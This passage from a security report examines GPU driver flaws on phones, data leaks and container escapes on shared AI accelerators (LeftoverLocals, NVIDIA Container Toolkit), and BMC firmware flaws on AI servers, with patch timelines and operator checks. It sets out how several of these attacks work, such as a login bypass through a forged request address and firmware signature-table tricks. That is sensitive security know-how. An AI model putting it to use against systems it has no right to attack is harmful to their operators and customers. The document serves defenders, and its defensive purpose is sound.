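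The error is in how the software keeps track of the phone's main memory, and many GPU drivers have errors in the same task. An attacker who can use the driver can exploit a flaw like this without running an AI model. The two EdgeTPU flaws in Google's June 2026 bulletin would be clearer examples of neural processor flaws, but there is no public record of an attack on either.

### How a fix reaches a phone

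Attackers exploited CVE-2026-21385, a flaw in Qualcomm's graphics software for phones, before it became public in March 2026. The flaw is an integer overflow, in which a result too large for the space available wraps round to a small number. For example, suppose a driver stores sizes in 32 bits and rounds a request for 4,294,967,290 bytes up to the next multiple of 4,096. The result wraps round to zero, so the driver reserves no memory and the data overwrites something else. The flaw affects 235 Qualcomm chips, according to Fox News' *Android fixes 129 security flaws in major phone update*.

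The fix had to pass through several organisations:

1. **The chip designer** writes the fix. Google reported the flaw to Qualcomm on 18 December 2025.
2. The chip designer notifies phone makers. Qualcomm did so on 2 February 2026, 46 days after the report, although Computer Weekly's *Zero-day in Android phone chips under active attack* says that some fixes were already going out in January.
3. **Google** adds the fix to an Android bulletin. It tells phone makers about every flaw at least a month beforehand, according to Help Net Security's *Google fixes actively exploited Android vulnerability (CVE-2025-48595)* (2026). This bulletin came out on 2 March, four weeks after Qualcomm's notice.
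4. **The phone maker** adapts the fix to each model and tests it. Google's own Pixel phones usually get updates first, while Samsung, Motorola and OnePlus often need more time.
5. **The network operator** may run its own tests before it lets the update through.
6. **The user** installs the update and restarts the phone.

Users cannot shorten the wait by installing Qualcomm's driver themselves. Adam Boynton of Jamf, which makes software for managing phones, told Computer Weekly that the wait after disclosure can last from days to months. If the phone maker and the network operator took six weeks, the phone would get the fix 116 days after Google's report and 42 days after the flaw became public.

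CISA added CVE-2026-21385 to its list on 3 March and gave agencies until 24 March to address it, according to The Hacker News' *Google Confirms CVE-2026-21385 in Qualcomm Android Component Exploited* (2026). This time the fix was already in Google's bulletin, so agencies with Pixel phones could meet the deadline by updating. Those with other phones still depended on the manufacturer for the fix.

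The security update date in a phone's settings can also mislead the owner. Android bulletins often have two patch levels, dated the 1st and the 5th of the month. The first covers Android itself, and the second adds fixes for the kernel and the chip makers' components. Focus.ua's *ОС Android нужно обязательно обновить в ноябре* reports 97 flaws in the second level for November 2026, including some in Mali and in PowerVR, a GPU design from Imagination Technologies. A phone that shows 1 November 2026 may therefore have none of that month's GPU driver fixes. Google's updates to parts of Android through the Play Store do not replace the chip makers' kernel drivers.

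Once a phone maker ends support for a model, that model stops receiving fixes even if the chip designer still writes them. Google plans to update the Pixel 6a until July 2027 and the Pixel 7 until October 2027.

### Project Zero's finding in 2022

In June 2022, Jann Horn, a Project Zero researcher, heard a colleague's talk about the exploited Mali flaw and began examining the driver. Within three weeks he found five more exploitable flaws. Arm fixed them in July and August and published the corrected source code. Project Zero waited another 30 days and then published its reports.

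Project Zero later checked its test phones and found that every one with a Mali GPU was still vulnerable. When Beer published this result in November, the fixes had not reached phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and others. No phone maker's bulletin mentioned CVE-2022-36449, Arm's identifier for the flaws.

By then, attackers could read both Arm's corrected code and a description of each flaw, while phone owners had no fix to install. Some attackers may not have needed the descriptions, since Beer heard from several sources that the same flaws were already on sale. This is hearsay but plausible, because attackers had used Mali flaws before.

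The finding shows that phones can remain unprotected for months even when the chip designer fixes a flaw within weeks. It covers only one team's test phones at one moment, so it does not establish the average delay.

Google's Android and Pixel teams told SecurityWeek that they planned to deliver Arm's fix. But changes can also be missed when fixes are carried over to a phone. GitHub's *Pwning Pixel 6 with a leftover patch* (2023) describes how the Pixel 6 received fixes for several known Mali flaws but lacked one change from the same Arm release. The omission meant a malicious app could still take over the kernel. An owner could not have discovered this from the list of fixed CVEs.

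### What has changed since

In 2022, Android bulletins already had a separate patch level for chip makers' fixes, but it didn't include the five Mali fixes. The November 2026 bulletin does include Mali fixes, and phone makers must install those that apply to a model before they can correctly give it the 5 November patch level. Arghire also reports that Arm disclosed nine Mali flaws in September, and some of the fixes in the bulletin may be for those flaws. If so, they took about two months to reach the bulletin, and phone makers then had to start their own work.

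Since July 2025, Project Zero has publicly named the affected product about a week after reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. Phone makers therefore know early to expect a fix and can ask the chip designer for it.

Long delays still happen, especially on devices that get less attention than phones. In *Amazon Fire TV Cube Rooted Using Four-Year-Old Arm Mali Vulnerability*, Ahmed (October 2026) reported that a Mali flaw from about 2022 could give someone full control of Amazon's third-generation Fire TV Cube. It was unclear whether Amazon had fixed the flaw.

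GPU drivers now seem to make up a smaller share of the Android flaws that attackers exploit. In YMS360's copy of the US list, 15 of the mobile entries from June 2024 to June 2026 are for products other than Apple's, and four of these concern Qualcomm graphics. In 2021 the count was five of seven zero-days, though the two counts do not cover quite the same things. A more recent graphics entry, CVE-2026-3909, which CISA added on 13 March 2026, is in Google's drawing library, Skia, rather than a GPU driver. Two other flaws exploited in 2026 were in the Android Framework, which apps use to request services from the system, and in the modem of Pixel phones, which Business Today's *Pixel phones targeted in zero day attacks* reported in September. In December, Google knew of no attacks on the 85 Android flaws it had just fixed, according to Infobae's *Google corrige 314 fallas de seguridad en Android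 y Chrome* (2026).

The software company Collabora is developing Tyr, a Mali kernel driver that could eventually prevent some of these errors. Tyr is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects most code that uses memory after freeing it. *Collabora advances Mali GPU support with Kraid compiler and Tyr Rust driver* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that Tyr had only got as far as starting the GPU's firmware by October 2026. Rust cannot check the GPU's own page tables, so programmers will still have to make sure the driver removes old entries. Tyr will not help phones that keep using Arm's existing driver.

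### NVIDIA, AMD and Intel on the US list

When CISA opened its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 3 November 2021, it included CVE-2021-28664, a flaw in the driver for Mali phone GPUs, according to GCVE (2026). CISA later added other phone GPU driver flaws, such as CVE-2023-4211 in the Mali kernel driver.

In early June 2025, the list had 1,360 entries, but none for any NVIDIA or AMD product. Intel had entries for remote management technology and a network diagnostics driver, but none for an accelerator driver. WatchStack's *gpu_display_driver*, a page that tracks NVIDIA's driver, listed 83 flaws in July 2026 and showed that none of them was on CISA's list. (Attackers have exploited a flaw in BMC firmware, but that is a different part of the server.)

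This absence is not very surprising. By mid-2025 there were a little under 300,000 published CVEs, and about one in 200 was on CISA's list. At that rate, 83 flaws would produce about 0.4 entries, and the most likely number is zero. This rough calculation assumes that NVIDIA's flaws are as likely to be listed as the average flaw, but it suggests that phone GPU drivers are unusual.

Another possibility is that attackers have used NVIDIA or AMD driver flaws without anyone noticing. CISA needs reliable evidence of an attack before it adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. For phones, much of this evidence comes from Google, which develops Android and employs researchers to track spyware. No organisation has a comparable view of AI servers. A failed attack on a GPU driver may only crash the machine, and operators of large clusters see many crashes with ordinary causes. A successful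 attacker controls the kernel and can delete the traces. A cloud provider that discovers an attack may not disclose it.

CISA's ratings of individual flaws do not settle whether attackers exploit them. For CVE-2025-23281, a use-after-free in NVIDIA's Windows driver, the record in GCVE (2025) lists the exploitation status as "none". CISA made this assessment three days after the record was published, too early to rule out later attacks.

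Windows PCs provide a better test of whether attacks on NVIDIA's driver are rare or just undetected, because many PCs run the driver and security companies monitor them closely. These companies can detect local attacks on graphics software. In May 2025, for example, CISA listed as exploited a use-after-free bug in the part of Windows that draws the desktop. If attackers had often used NVIDIA's Windows driver to gain control of PCs, somebody would probably have noticed, so such attacks are probably rare.

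The evidence for AI servers is weaker, but attackers there often have easier options. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that in September 2026 CISA added exploited flaws to its catalog, including ones in LiteLLM, which passes requests to language models, and Starlette, a framework for web services. An attacker who takes over a program like LiteLLM may be able to copy its passwords and its users' messages without attacking the kernel. On a company's own servers, then, attacks on the driver are also more likely to be rare than to be common but undetected. Undetected attacks are most plausible on rented GPUs with shared drivers, where attackers have more reason to use a driver flaw because it can expose other customers' data.

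### What carries over to data centres

| | Phones | AI servers |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the driver | Any app, and sometimes a web page | Any customer on a rented GPU; on a company's own server, anyone who can run a program there |
| What a driver flaw gives an attacker | One person's messages, photos and location | Models and data, possibly those of many customers |
| How many products one flaw affects | Often hundreds of phone models | Often several generations of NVIDIA GPUs |
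| Who can install a fix | The user, after the phone maker has prepared it | The operator, directly from NVIDIA or AMD |
| Who looks for attacks | Google and outside researchers | Mainly the operator |

The technical lessons from phones apply most directly to data-centre GPUs, because the drivers for both do much the same job with the same privileges. NVIDIA's 2026 bulletins describe the same kinds of error as the Mali and Adreno cases, including use-after-free and missing access checks. Horn's five discoveries also suggest that when one flaw in a driver has been exploited, the surrounding code is worth searching for more.

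The long delivery chain for phone fixes is less relevant to AI accelerators. An operator can install NVIDIA's driver as soon as NVIDIA releases it, so most of the delay comes from the operator's own testing and scheduling. However, customers have to wait for another company, as phone owners do, when NVIDIA supplies firmware through a server manufacturer or when a cloud provider maintains the driver.

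Attackers may also have less reason to target the GPU driver on a company's own AI server than on a phone. Someone who wants to spy on a phone usually has to escape the sandbox, and the GPU driver is one of the few ways out that every app can reach. On the server, the program that answers users may already have access to everything the attacker wants. If companies start to isolate those programs more strictly, the driver could become a more attractive target, because a program that runs a model would need the GPU even if it were blocked from most of the system.

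## Data leaks and incomplete fixes on shared accelerators

Several unrelated customers may share a data-centre GPU, because one small model rarely keeps a large GPU busy and sharing saves operators money. Operators depend on software and hardware to keep each customer's data from the others. In the two cases below, this separation failed, and some operators remained exposed even after installing an update.

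### How several users share one GPU

The simplest way to share a GPU is for programs on the same server to take turns. An AI model runs as a long series of short GPU programs, each doing one operation such as multiplying two matrices. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) reports that the GPU usually finishes one of these short programs before starting another user's. Page tables protect each user's data in the GPU's main memory, but not in the small, fast memory next to the cores, so the GPU or its driver has to clear the fast memory between users.

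A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it its own view of the machine. Linux keeps containers' files and processes apart, but two containers sharing a GPU take turns on it much like two ordinary programs.

A hypervisor keeps virtual machines apart, and the operator can give each machine a whole GPU or a share of one. On NVIDIA GPUs, sharing relies on the Virtual GPU Manager, the component with the critical flaw CVE-2026-47574.

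| Arrangement | What users share | What keeps them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Programs taking turns | The host's kernel, the GPU driver and the GPU | Page tables for main GPU memory; clearing for the fast memory |
| Containers | The same | The Linux kernel and the container software; on the GPU, the same as above |
| Virtual machines with part of a GPU each | The hypervisor and the GPU | The hypervisor and the GPU vendor's software on the host |
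| Virtual machines with a whole GPU each | The hypervisor, and the GPU with whoever rents it next | The hypervisor, the IOMMU and clearing between rentals |

The cloud security company Wiz studied services including Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. It found that AI services tend to run customers' models in containers on shared machines, where different customers may use the same GPU. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought large cloud providers such as AWS were unlikely to share GPUs this way, but had no conclusive evidence.

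### LeftoverLocals

A GPU's cores are divided into groups called compute units, each with a small amount of fast local memory. Programs copy data they will use repeatedly into this memory. On some GPUs, the data stayed there after a program ended, and the next program could read it even if the two programs belonged to different users. *LeftoverLocals*, a disclosure published by the security company Trail of Bits on 16 January 2024, lists AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination as vendors affected by this flaw (CVE-2023-4969).

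Sorensen and Khlaaf, who worked at Trail of Bits, tested for the leak with two programs. A "writer" filled the local memory with a known number, and a "listener" then read that memory without writing to it first. If the listener found the number, the GPU was leaking. They tested GPUs from seven vendors and saw the leak on eight devices, all with AMD, Apple or Qualcomm chips.

The researchers found only zeros on the one Imagination device they tested, but Google later found the leak on other Imagination GPUs. A clean result on one device is therefore weak evidence about a vendor's other products. The NVIDIA card they tested also showed only zeros, and NVIDIA confirmed that its devices were not affected. Earlier researchers had found similar leaks on NVIDIA GPUs, which may be why the company had already dealt with the problem.

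The researchers then used the leak to read another user's chatbot session. The victim ran an open model with 7 billion parameters on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, using a modified copy of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. The card has about 5.5 megabytes of local memory, 64 kilobytes in each of its 84 compute units. The model has 33 layers, and reading all the local memory once per layer gives about 181 megabytes, the amount the researchers report leaking per query.

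That is too little to copy the whole model, but enough to identify which public model the victim is using, which the attacker can then download. The input to the model's last layer is only 4 kilobytes, so all of it fits in local memory and leaks. With this input and the downloaded weights, the attacker can calculate the text that the victim sees.

Sorensen and Khlaaf recovered most of the chatbot's answer. Some words were missing or repeated, and a few were replaced with related words, such as the name of a different technology company. They describe the accuracy as high but give no error rate.

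The attack has several limits. The researchers replaced part of llama.cpp's arithmetic code with a version closer to normal GPU practice, and they say that attacking the original code would be more complicated. The attacker also has to use the same GPU at the same time as the victim. If the victim's model is private, the attacker still gets fragments of data but cannot easily turn them into text. However, the attacker needs no special privileges and leaves almost no trace, so a victim would be unlikely to notice the attack.

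Mesa, a set of open-source graphics drivers, cleared local memory on AMD GPUs by running a second program after each program. This defence did not work reliably because another user's listener could run between the two and read the memory before it was cleared. To prevent this, the GPU must not run anything else until the clearing is complete.

### AMD's repair, product by product

AMD published a bulletin on the day of the disclosure but did not start releasing fixes until May 2024. For data-centre accelerators, AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* lists separate fixes for leaks between virtual machines and for leaks between programs on the same machine.

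| Product | Leaks between virtual machines | Leaks within one machine or virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| MI300X | Host driver, May 2024 | ROCm 6.2.4 |
| MI300A | Not applicable | ROCm 6.2.4 |
| MI250 | Not applicable | ROCm 6.3.1 |
| MI210 | Host driver 7.0.5 and the MU4 firmware update, 9 June 2025 | ROCm 6.3.1 |
| MI25, Radeon PRO V520, V620 and V710 | Contact AMD | Contact AMD |

Sorensen and Khlaaf had expected products that divide a GPU among virtual machines would prevent the leak. AMD's fixes for the MI210 and MI300X suggest that virtual machines alone were not enough. Owners of an MI210 shared in this way waited 510 days after the disclosure for a fix.

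Graphics card owners also waited a long time for a fix. The fix for the RX 7000 series, which includes the card in the chatbot attack, reached Windows on 5 June 2025. For the RX 6000 series, AMD released a Linux fix on 21 May 2025 but planned the Windows fix for October. The researchers had seen the leak on an RX 6700 XT under Windows, so in the summer of 2025 an owner of that card could have the latest driver and still be exposed to the leak.

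After installing the right version, an administrator must also turn on AMD's fix, a new operating mode that is off by default. In this mode, the GPU runs only one process at a time and clears its registers, the cores' smallest and fastest storage, before starting the next. AMD mentions only registers in its description of the mode, so operators should test whether it also clears local memory.

AMD gives no percentage for the slowdown but says it depends on how many processes would otherwise run in parallel. Suppose four users each run a small model that needs a quarter of the GPU for an hour. In parallel they finish in one hour, but one at a time they take four, plus a little time for clearing. If each model fills the GPU, the users have to take turns anyway and lose only the clearing time.

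**Example – an MI210 server divided into virtual machines**

In mid-2025, an operator installs host driver 7.0.5 and confirms the version number. The server may still lack three things:

- the MU4 firmware update, which the bulletin lists in addition to the driver
- ROCm 6.3.1 inside each virtual machine, which protects programs there from one another and which the customer may have to install
- the new mode, which stays off until an administrator follows AMD's instructions for that product.

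An inventory that records only the host driver would list this server as repaired.

Operators should turn the mode on wherever strangers share an AMD GPU. On a server that runs only one company's trusted programs, the added protection may not be worth the loss of speed.

### The first Container Toolkit flaw and its incomplete fix

NVIDIA's GPUs did not have this leak, but the Container Toolkit, the software that connects them to containers, has had a series of serious flaws. The toolkit runs on the host with full privileges. When a container starts, the toolkit makes the GPU and the driver's libraries available inside it, before all the container's restrictions are in force. The toolkit also works on files from the container's image, the bundle of files from which the container starts. An attacker who supplies the image can therefore try to use the toolkit to attack the host.

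Wiz reported the first of these flaws, CVE-2024-0132, to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024. It was a time-of-check time-of-use flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The toolkit checked a file and used it later, and a malicious image could change what was there in between. This let a container read every file on the host and then take full control of the host. On a shared host, that exposes every other customer's models and data.

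Wiz later reported that several cloud providers were vulnerable, and that in some cases an attacker could have taken over a whole cluster shared by many customers. The flaw also affected gVisor, Google's software for isolating containers more strictly.

NVIDIA released version 1.16.2 with a fix on 26 September, 25 days after the report. Its own security team then found that the fix was incomplete, and Wiz withheld the technical details while NVIDIA worked on a second one. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* describes how the company also found the gap while reviewing the patch. Yupeng (2025), in *CVE-2025-23359*, credits Huawei researcher Lei Wang with finding a way around the first fix.

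The remaining flaw, CVE-2025-23359, has a score of 8.3, against 9.0 for the original, and affects versions up to 1.17.3. Yupeng's notice appeared on 14 February 2025, 141 days after the first fix. Until then, most operators with version 1.16.2 had no reason to think they were still vulnerable. According to AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory*, version 1.17.1 fixed three other toolkit flaws in January. Some operators had probably installed that update, but it left them exposed to CVE-2025-23359.

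Version 1.17.4 contains the second fix, but Trend Micro found that it is still vulnerable if the operator enables a feature that lets the toolkit use certain CUDA libraries from the container. An operator might do so because an application stopped working after the update. Checking the version number alone would not reveal the vulnerability.

### The flaws of 2025 and 2026

Wiz entered a separate toolkit flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that a helper program in the toolkit ran with the host's privileges but accepted settings from the container's image, so a malicious image could run its own code on the host. The consequences for other customers were the same as in 2024.

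NVIDIA's bulletin of 15 July gives the flaw a score of 9.0. It lists the flaw as fixed in toolkit version 1.17.8 and in version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a cluster. CERT-Renater, a French research network's security team, reprinted the bulletin in *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025). Wiz lists GPU Operator 25.3.1 as still affected, but NVIDIA is the better source on its own software versions.

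The new flaw, CVE-2025-23266, put at risk operators who had used a workaround for the old ones. The workaround was to run the toolkit in a mode based on the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way of giving containers access to devices. Yupeng recommended CDI mode as an alternative to updating because it avoids the faulty code from 2024. In toolkit versions before 1.17.5, however, the new flaw affects only CDI mode.

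| Toolkit version | Exposed in ordinary mode to | Exposed in CDI mode to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16.1 | CVE-2024-0132, CVE-2025-23359 | CVE-2025-23266 |
| 1.16.2 to 1.17.3 | CVE-2025-23359 | CVE-2025-23266 |
| 1.17.4 | None of the three | CVE-2025-23266 |
| 1.17.5 to 1.17.7 | CVE-2025-23266 | CVE-2025-23266 |
| 1.17.8 and later | None of the three | None of the three |

The table applies to servers with default settings apart from the mode. It also shows that updating can add a flaw, since a server in ordinary mode became vulnerable to CVE-2025-23266 when its operator moved from 1.17.4 to 1.17.5. Operators who could not install 1.17.8 could turn off the affected helper program. The program helps containers use a newer version of CUDA than the host's driver supports, so servers with old drivers are the most likely to need it.

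Another time-of-check time-of-use flaw followed in 2026. *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, dates it to 1 July and gives it a score of 8.5. An attacker might use the flaw to run code, gain higher privileges and change data. The published descriptions do not establish whether it is in the same code as the 2024 flaw.

The flaw affects toolkit versions up to 1.19.0, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as fixed. Amazon Linux received its fix on 20 July, according to AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297* (2026). In November, OffSeq, a site that tracks flaws, listed no known attacks and no fixed version, so readers could have concluded that no fix existed.

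Because one tool has had so many flaws, operators should not rely on containers alone to separate unrelated users. Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. Containers also share a Linux kernel, which is another reason to add such a barrier. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that 5,976 kernel flaws had become public in 2026 by October. Only some of these flaws help an attacker escape from a container, but an attacker needs just one that does.

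An operator can keep the convenience of containers by giving each customer a virtual machine and running that customer's containers inside it. An attacker who escapes a container then reaches only their own virtual machine. Where virtual machines share a GPU, the operator also needs to update the Virtual GPU Manager. AhnLab's list for January 2025 includes two flaws in vGPU software on the host, one of which could corrupt memory.

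### How to check that a fix works

Version numbers are still a useful first check because a program can collect them from thousands of servers. But Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit &lt; 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* (2025), a test for a widely used scanner, relies entirely on the version the toolkit reports, so it would flag version 1.17.4 even in ordinary mode, where the July flaws do not apply. This kind of mistake wastes some of an operator's time, but a check that passes an AMD server with the new mode switched off is more dangerous.

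The operator should therefore turn each bulletin into a list of conditions that covers versions, firmware, modes and settings. A script can check these conditions after each server restarts. It should run again after every later update, in case the update has restored the defaults.

For a data leak, the operator can also test the hardware directly with programs published by Trail of Bits. A writer program stores a known number on the GPU and a listener program tries to read it, so the test needs no real data. The operator should run the two programs on a spare server from separate accounts, containers or virtual machines, depending on how customers share the GPU. The listener should find the number before the fix but not after it. If it didn't find the number before the fix, the test may not work on that GPU.

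This kind of test can show which devices still leak data when the vendor has not said. On 10 January 2024, Sorensen and Khlaaf retested Apple devices and found that an iPad Air no longer leaked but a MacBook Air with the M2 chip still did. Apple first replied to them three days later and did not tell them which fixes it had installed on which devices.

**Example – how many clean runs are enough**

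Suppose an incomplete repair, like the clearing in Mesa, still leaks the number in one run out of 100. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in 100 runs is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 300 runs, it is about 5%. The operator should therefore run the test several hundred times, with both programs busy, before trusting the result.

A container escape is harder to test, because somebody has to try a real attack on an isolated machine. Passing the test rules out only the attacks that the tester tried. The original attack on CVE-2024-0132 could have failed on version 1.16.2 while Wang's variation succeeded. Trend Micro advises organisations to validate every patch immediately, but few operators have the staff to look for new variations. Most can do more for their customers by checking the toolkit's mode and settings and running untrusted images inside virtual machines.

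None of these checks shows whether someone exploited the flaw before the fix. The toolkit runs when a container starts, so updating it does not remove an attacker who has already taken over the host. If a vulnerable host ran untrusted images, the operator should look for signs of an intrusion and, if there are any, reinstall the host and replace the passwords and keys stored on it.

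## Flaws in the controllers that manage AI servers

A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, operating system and flash memory chip. Reinstalling the host's operating system or replacing its disk doesn't remove malicious code that an attacker has put in that chip, and the code keeps running while the server is switched off.

### What a BMC can do

BMCs let operators deal with a hung server without going to the rack. Over the management network, they can control the server's power and firmware, see its screen, send it keystrokes and change its start-up settings. Many BMCs accept these commands through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers.

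An attacker can use the same functions to take over the host. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers did this with BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use. They found 18 flaws and wrote working attacks for nine of them. One flaw let them run code on the BMC without logging in. They then used the BMC's remote keyboard to change the host's start-up options and got a command line on the host without a password. Secure Boot was off on that machine, but they also showed that the BMC could turn it off by writing to the host's flash chip.

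Access to the GPUs often goes through a second controller. NVIDIA sells an eight-GPU board called HGX that other companies build into their servers, and it uses similar boards in its own DGX servers. According to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*, the DGX B200 has one tray with the processors and the BMC, and another with the GPUs, the switches between them and the HGX Management Controller (HMC). The HMC manages the GPU tray much as the BMC manages the whole server.

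An operator can update the GPU tray by sending a firmware package to the BMC over the network. Lenovo explains that on one of its compute trays, updating the HMC firmware through the BMC also updates the firmware of the processors and GPUs. Someone who controls the BMC can therefore interfere with GPU updates, for example by blocking a fix. Installing forged GPU firmware is harder because the chips check signatures.

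### The MegaRAC login bypass

In March 2025, the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's BMC firmware, MegaRAC, that lets an attacker skip the login and create an administrator account. A host can send requests to its own BMC over an internal connection, and MegaRAC can accept them without a password. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* explains that the code decided whether a request was internal by reading an address in the request itself, which the sender could forge.

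An attacker who exploits the flaw can install malware or ransomware, restart the server endlessly, or damage it by raising the voltage. Eclypsium gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 for a BMC exposed to the internet. The score is 9.6 under CVSS version 3 and 9.4 under version 4 for a BMC that attackers can reach only from a neighbouring network.

Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on the HPE Cray XD670, a server for eight NVIDIA GPUs, and on an Asus server, and found it in the code of an ASRock Rack device. It estimated that the flaw affected more than a dozen manufacturers. Owners can't tell from a server's brand alone whether it has the flaw, because one company may use several kinds of BMC firmware. According to Network World, HPE uses MegaRAC in its Cray and Apollo lines but its own iLO in its mainstream ProLiant servers.

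AMI could not send its fix directly to operators. Each server maker had to build it into its own firmware first:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 March 2025 | AMI releases patches to server makers, and the CVE record appears |
| Later in March | Eclypsium publishes the details; HPE and Lenovo already have updates |
| 28 March | NetApp, which makes storage systems, issues its own notice |
| 25 June | CISA adds the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities |
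| 16 July | Deadline for US civilian agencies to act |

Operators had at most 106 days between AMI's release of the patch (The Hacker News, 2025) and the first official notice of attacks, and less if their server's maker was slow to pass on the patch. They also had to take servers out of service to install the update. MITRE's *CVE-2024-54085* links to NetApp's notice.

Little is public about the attacks. In March, Eclypsium knew of none but warned that an exploit would be easy to write because AMI does not encrypt the firmware. The CISA entry in NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* has only a name, two dates and an instruction to apply the fix or stop using the product. The listing means that somebody had used the flaw, but it does not identify the attackers or victims, or give the number of servers or organisations affected.

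Cyber Security News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist* (2026) notes that this was reportedly the first BMC flaw on the list. TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk* points out that security software on the host cannot detect activity on the BMC, so attackers may have used other BMC flaws unnoticed.

The flaw closely resembles CVE-2023-34329, another login bypass that Eclypsium found in MegaRAC in 2023. AMI's patch fixed that flaw, but the new one then appeared in related code. Eclypsium could not determine whether the patch was incomplete or a different change introduced the new flaw.

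### Supermicro's three attempts at a fix

In January 2025, Supermicro, another large server maker, disclosed a flaw in how its BMCs check new firmware before installing it. NVIDIA's researchers had found the flaw, CVE-2024-10237, and Supermicro's first fix for it was incomplete. According to The Hacker News (2025), the check has three steps. The BMC reads Supermicro's public key from its flash chip, then looks in the uploaded file for a table of the parts that the signature covers. It then computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of those parts and compares it with the signature.

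The BMC takes the table from the file it is checking, so an attacker could alter the table to make the BMC check a genuine copy of Supermicro's code but install different code. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), by a researcher at the firmware security company Binarly, showed that this was still possible after the first fix. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) showed a way around the second fix. The accompanying table shows all three rounds for one motherboard, the X12STW-F.

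| Flaw | Why the check failed | Fixed firmware |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | The BMC accepted any table in the file | 01.06.17, which did not fully work |
| CVE-2025-7937 | The BMC could use a false table instead of the genuine one | 01.07.09, which did not fully work |
| CVE-2025-12006 | Supermicro had added new checks but removed the earlier ones | 01.08.08, January 2026 |

Ivanov found similar flaws, CVE-2025-6198 and CVE-2025-12007, in a second version of the check on the X13SEM-F board. That board has a root of trust, a hardware feature meant to stop altered firmware from starting. His altered kernel ran anyway because the feature checked only the boot loader, the small program that starts the BMC's operating system.

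To use these flaws, an attacker needs administrator access to the BMC or has to trick an administrator into installing the file. They are therefore harder to exploit than the MegaRAC flaw, and Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) gives CVE-2025-7937 a score of 7.2. The advantage for the attacker is that altered firmware would keep control of both the BMC and the host even after an operator changed a stolen password. It could also interfere with later updates or falsely report that they had succeeded. Replacing it reliably might then require rewriting the flash chip with separate equipment.

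Ivanov reviewed the January 2026 code and concluded that it blocks these attacks, but he was concerned that Supermicro still signs firmware with the same key. He also noted that on the X13SEM-F the new checks run inside the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker who already has full control might bypass them. An operator who suspects an intrusion should therefore not rely on the update alone to remove it.

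Both boards are general-purpose models, and Binarly lists the affected products only as "multiple". Owners of Supermicro's GPU servers have to look up their own board, because a version that is safe on one board may not be safe on another.

### NVIDIA's own controllers

The HMC is a second barrier between an attacker on the BMC and the GPU tray, but it has had flaws too. NIST's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail* describes one in eight-GPU Hopper boards that let a BMC administrator gain administrator access to the HMC. The attacker could then run code there, read or change data, or stop the controller from working. In March 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council reported a severity score of 8.1 and listed HGX firmware 1.6.0 as the fix.

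The MegaRAC and HMC flaws were public in the same month. On a server with MegaRAC and a Hopper board, such as the XD670, an attacker might have been able to use the MegaRAC flaw to take over the BMC, then the HMC flaw to reach the GPU tray. No one has publicly reported such an attack. Each flaw has its own fix, so an operator who installed only the BMC update would have left the HMC flaw unpatched.

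NVIDIA disclosed the same kind of flaw in newer products six months later. CVE-2025-23337 affects the GB200, GB300 and B300, according to GCVE (2025). The affected versions include some early ones, such as a development release for the GB300, so NVIDIA may have caught the flaw before many customers had that product. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) gives a score of only 6.7, although the description matches the Hopper flaw almost word for word, probably because NVIDIA made different assumptions about how hard the attack is. Heise's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* reported no attacks on the flaws that NVIDIA fixed in DGX, HGX and its network products that month.

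AMD's MI300X boards have a similar component, the Satellite Management Controller. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) describes flaws that let a privileged attacker delete files on the controller or crash its services. Owners of the affected server need a new GPU firmware bundle because updating the motherboard's BIOS does not fix the controller.

Cyber Security News also reports two flaws, CVE-2024-57256 and CVE-2024-57258, in U-Boot, the boot loader of the DGX B200's BMC. The article, which promotes Eclypsium's products, cites NVIDIA's firmware guide as its source for the flaws and says NVIDIA has patched both. Flaws in the boot loader matter because it runs before the BMC's operating system and can change what starts after it.

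Updating all this firmware takes much longer than installing a driver. To update even one GPU in a DGX B200, operators have to flash the whole GPU tray, according to NVIDIA's *Known Issues*. Servers with very old GPU firmware need an intermediate version first.

**Example – one firmware release on a DGX B200**

NVIDIA's release 26.07.1, from July 2026, includes security fixes for the GPU tray. The *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists how long each part takes to update from the previous release. The BMC alone takes about 25 minutes. The whole motherboard tray takes about 69 minutes if the operator updates its parts in parallel, and the GPU tray takes another 11.

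That makes 80 minutes for one server, not counting the time to finish running jobs, restart and test. Some parts start using their new firmware only after someone cuts and restores power to the whole server. The BMC can then take up to ten minutes to become available.

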